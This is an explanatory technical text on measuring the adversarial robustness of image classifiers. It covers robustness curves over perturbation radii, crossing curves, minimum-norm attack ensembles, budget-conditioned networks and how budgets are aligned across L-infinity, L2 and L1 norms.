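Researchers can report the error at every radius instead of justifying a single one. Göpfert and colleagues defined the robustness curve of a classifier in 2019. For each radius ε, it gives the share of pictures that the classifier gets wrong under some perturbation of size at most ε, so a benchmark result at 8/255 is one point on the curve. At radius zero the curve equals the ordinary error, and it never falls as ε grows.

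Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that few robustness papers examined radii extensively. Of 22 papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported a single radius, five reported a handful, and five examined them extensively. Three of those last five studied randomized smoothing, which produces a certified radius for each picture anyway.

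They mainly argue that curves can cross. They compared small CIFAR-10 networks released by Croce, Hein and collaborators. The table gives the error under L-infinity attacks for ordinary adversarial training, Wong and Kolter's certified training, MMR (the single-norm forerunner of MMR-Universal) combined with adversarial training, and MMR-Universal.

| Radius | Adversarial training | Certified training | MMR with adversarial training | MMR-Universal |
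|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four methods at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. If error rises linearly between the first two radii, adversarial training and certified training have equal error at about 1.9/255. Croce and Hein tested almost exactly at that point, at 2/255, so a slightly different budget would have favoured one or the other.

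Risse and colleagues proved that curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite sets of radii with no radius in common, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every radius in the first set and the other is more robust at every radius in the second. The proof places two classes of points on a line with a wide gap between them. Classifier A puts its boundary at the left edge of the gap, close to only the left class, and classifier B puts its boundary at the right edge, close to only the right class.

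Suppose the left class has points at distances 1 and 4 from A's boundary, and the right class has points at distances 2 and 3 from B's. At a radius of 1, A loses one point and B loses none. At a radius of 3, A has lost only one point but B has lost two. Adding more points at suitable distances produces more crossings.

Two robustness curves can cross in L2 without crossing in L-infinity, even for linear classifiers, because the conversion factor between norms differs by classifier. Risse and colleagues found that the choice of norm also changed which of two trained networks was more robust at customary radii. A network trained with MMR against L2 perturbations was more robust than MMR-Universal at 2/255 in L-infinity but less robust at 0.1 in L2.

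To judge which part of a curve matters, they suggest measuring the distance between images of different classes. In a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the smallest such distances were 0.27 in L-infinity, 3.61 in L2 and 130.8 in L1. As in the calculation by Bhagoji and colleagues, no classifier can get both images in a pair right once the budget reaches half the distance between them. The standard CIFAR-10 budgets are far below half these distances.

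On MNIST the smallest distances were 3.03 in L2 and 19.2 in L1, which puts the limits, at half those distances, at 1.52 and 9.6. The L2 budget of 2 and the L1 budgets of 10 and 12 exceed these limits, so perfect robust accuracy is impossible at those budgets, though perhaps only because of a few unusual digits. Maini and colleagues' original L2 budget of 1.5 is just below the limit.

Curves take much more computation than a single test, because they need the smallest successful perturbation for each picture.

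### Minimum-norm attacks in 2026

Scionis and colleagues made the computation more manageable by using minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes a picture's label. After one run, the accuracy at any radius is the share of pictures whose perturbation is larger than that radius. No single attack finds the smallest perturbation on every picture, so they combined several and kept the smallest perturbation found for each picture.

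They divided a fixed number of passes through the network among the attacks, always giving more to the attack that improved the result most per added pass. They chose the allocation using 17 networks and tested it on 13 others. With 12,000 passes, the combined curves were at least as close as AutoAttack's to the best available estimate on all 13 networks in L1, 12 in L2 and 10 in L-infinity. AutoAttack was still slightly better at the usual L-infinity radius, the setting it was originally designed for.

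In L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking as the radius changed. At a radius of 0.5, an L-infinity-trained network from Wang's group beat a multi-norm network from Maini's group by 70.3% to 58.9%, but their order reversed at a larger radius.

Scionis and colleagues rank networks by the area under each curve, which avoids choosing a radius. They divide this area by the area for a hypothetical network that does as well on each picture as the best real network for that picture. The table gives this score as a percentage for four of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, with their ranks in brackets.

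| Network | Trained in | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal's group | L-infinity | 87.7 (1st) | 54.2 (16th) | 25.5 (14th) |
| Rade's group | L2 | 54.5 (12th) | 82.0 (1st) | 64.1 (2nd) |
| Jiang's group | L1 | 43.3 (16th) | 73.9 (3rd) | 81.9 (1st) |
| Maini's group | All three | 45.6 (15th) | 60.4 (7th) | 60.0 (3rd) |

At the usual L2 radius of 0.5, the L-infinity-trained and L1-trained networks are almost tied, at 62.7% and 62.2%. Over the whole curve, the L1-trained network leads by almost 20 points because it is more robust at larger radii. Transfer from L-infinity training to L2 therefore looks good partly because the usual L2 budget is small.

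The area also depends on the choice to weight equal stretches of radius equally, even where the radius is so large that few people would call the perturbation small. It depends on which networks are compared, because a new one can raise the standard and change every network's score. All the attacks use gradients, so a network that masks its gradients could score too well.

Conventions for ImageNet budgets still differ widely. For single-radius comparisons, Scionis and colleagues used an L1 budget of 40, less than a sixth of Croce and Hein's 255. Five of the ten L-infinity-trained networks in the Scionis study kept between 32% and 41% accuracy in L1, whereas none of Croce and Hein's four exceeded 3.1%. The networks aren't all the same, but the difference in budget probably explains much of the gap in accuracy.

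### One network for many budgets

The training budget is also a choice, and the accuracy curves of networks trained at different budgets cross too. In Hou and Liu's experiments, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained at 1/255 was more accurate than one trained at 8/255 under attacks of 1/255 (86.8% to 80.3%), but less accurate under attacks of 8/255 (20.5% to 43.1%). They propose the Threat Conditional Network, a single network that takes the L-infinity budget as a second input.

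A small added network converts the budget into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's internal values:

adjusted values = (1 + Γ(ε)) · original values + B(ε)

Here Γ(ε) and B(ε) are the outputs of the added network, which increases the number of parameters by only 4.6%. During training, each attack uses a budget drawn at random from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with extra weight on 0. The table compares the trained model with separate networks when each is attacked with 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

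| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each budget | 95.1% | 86.8% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 43.1% |
| Trained at 8/255 only | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| Conditional, given the true budget | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |
| Conditional, always given 8/255 | 87.4% | 83.7% | 79.6% | 69.8% | 45.2% |

The network's behaviour changes with the budget it receives, so the third row isn't the robustness curve of one classifier. The row's results also require the defender to know how strong the attack will be, which Hou and Liu acknowledge as a limitation. The last row doesn't require this, and it still improves on ordinary training at 8/255 by 2 to 4 points at every radius. At 4/255, the network does better when given 8/255 than when given the true budget, so the conditioning doesn't always select the best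 behaviour.

The method also worked at L-infinity budgets not used in training. At 6/255, the network scored 57.6% when given the next higher training budget, compared with 54.5% for ordinary training at 8/255. The method was less successful on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of 64 × 64 images, where a conditional WideResNet-28-10 scored 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for a network trained only for that budget.

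### Aligning two norms

Reporting accuracy as a curve over radii avoids choosing one radius within a norm, but it doesn't determine which L1 radius to pair with which L-infinity radius. Union accuracy depends on a radius in every norm, so a full report would be a surface over three budgets, not a curve. Scaling all three budgets together gives a curve again, but someone must first choose their ratios.

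The rules for setting those proportions give different results. The table lists the L2 and L1 budgets that each rule implies when the CIFAR-10 L-infinity budget is 8/255. For the distances between classes, it scales the smallest distances in Risse and colleagues' sample so that the L-infinity distance becomes 8/255.

| Rule | L2 budget | L1 budget | Hull radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | 0.5 | 12 | 0.61 |
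| MNIST proportions | 0.31 | 4.9 | 0.39 |
| Equal volume | 0.84 | 35.5 | 1.06 |
| Equal adversarial training accuracy | 1.0 | 7 | 0.47 |
| Smallest distance between classes | 0.42 | 15 | 0.69 |

The L1 budgets differ by a factor of seven and the L2 budgets by a factor of three. Only the rule based on training accuracy gives an L2 budget larger than the hull radius. The distances between classes give budgets close to the conventional ones, although nobody seems to have chosen the conventional budgets for that reason. Each distance comes from a single closest pair of images, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

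Budgets don't need to be aligned across norms if one network is more robust than another at every L-infinity radius and less robust at every L1 radius, because each network is then better in one norm whatever the budgets. The areas above suggest that the L-infinity-trained and L1-trained networks conflict in this way, but confirming it would require checking the curves, because two curves can cross at small radii and still have very different areas.
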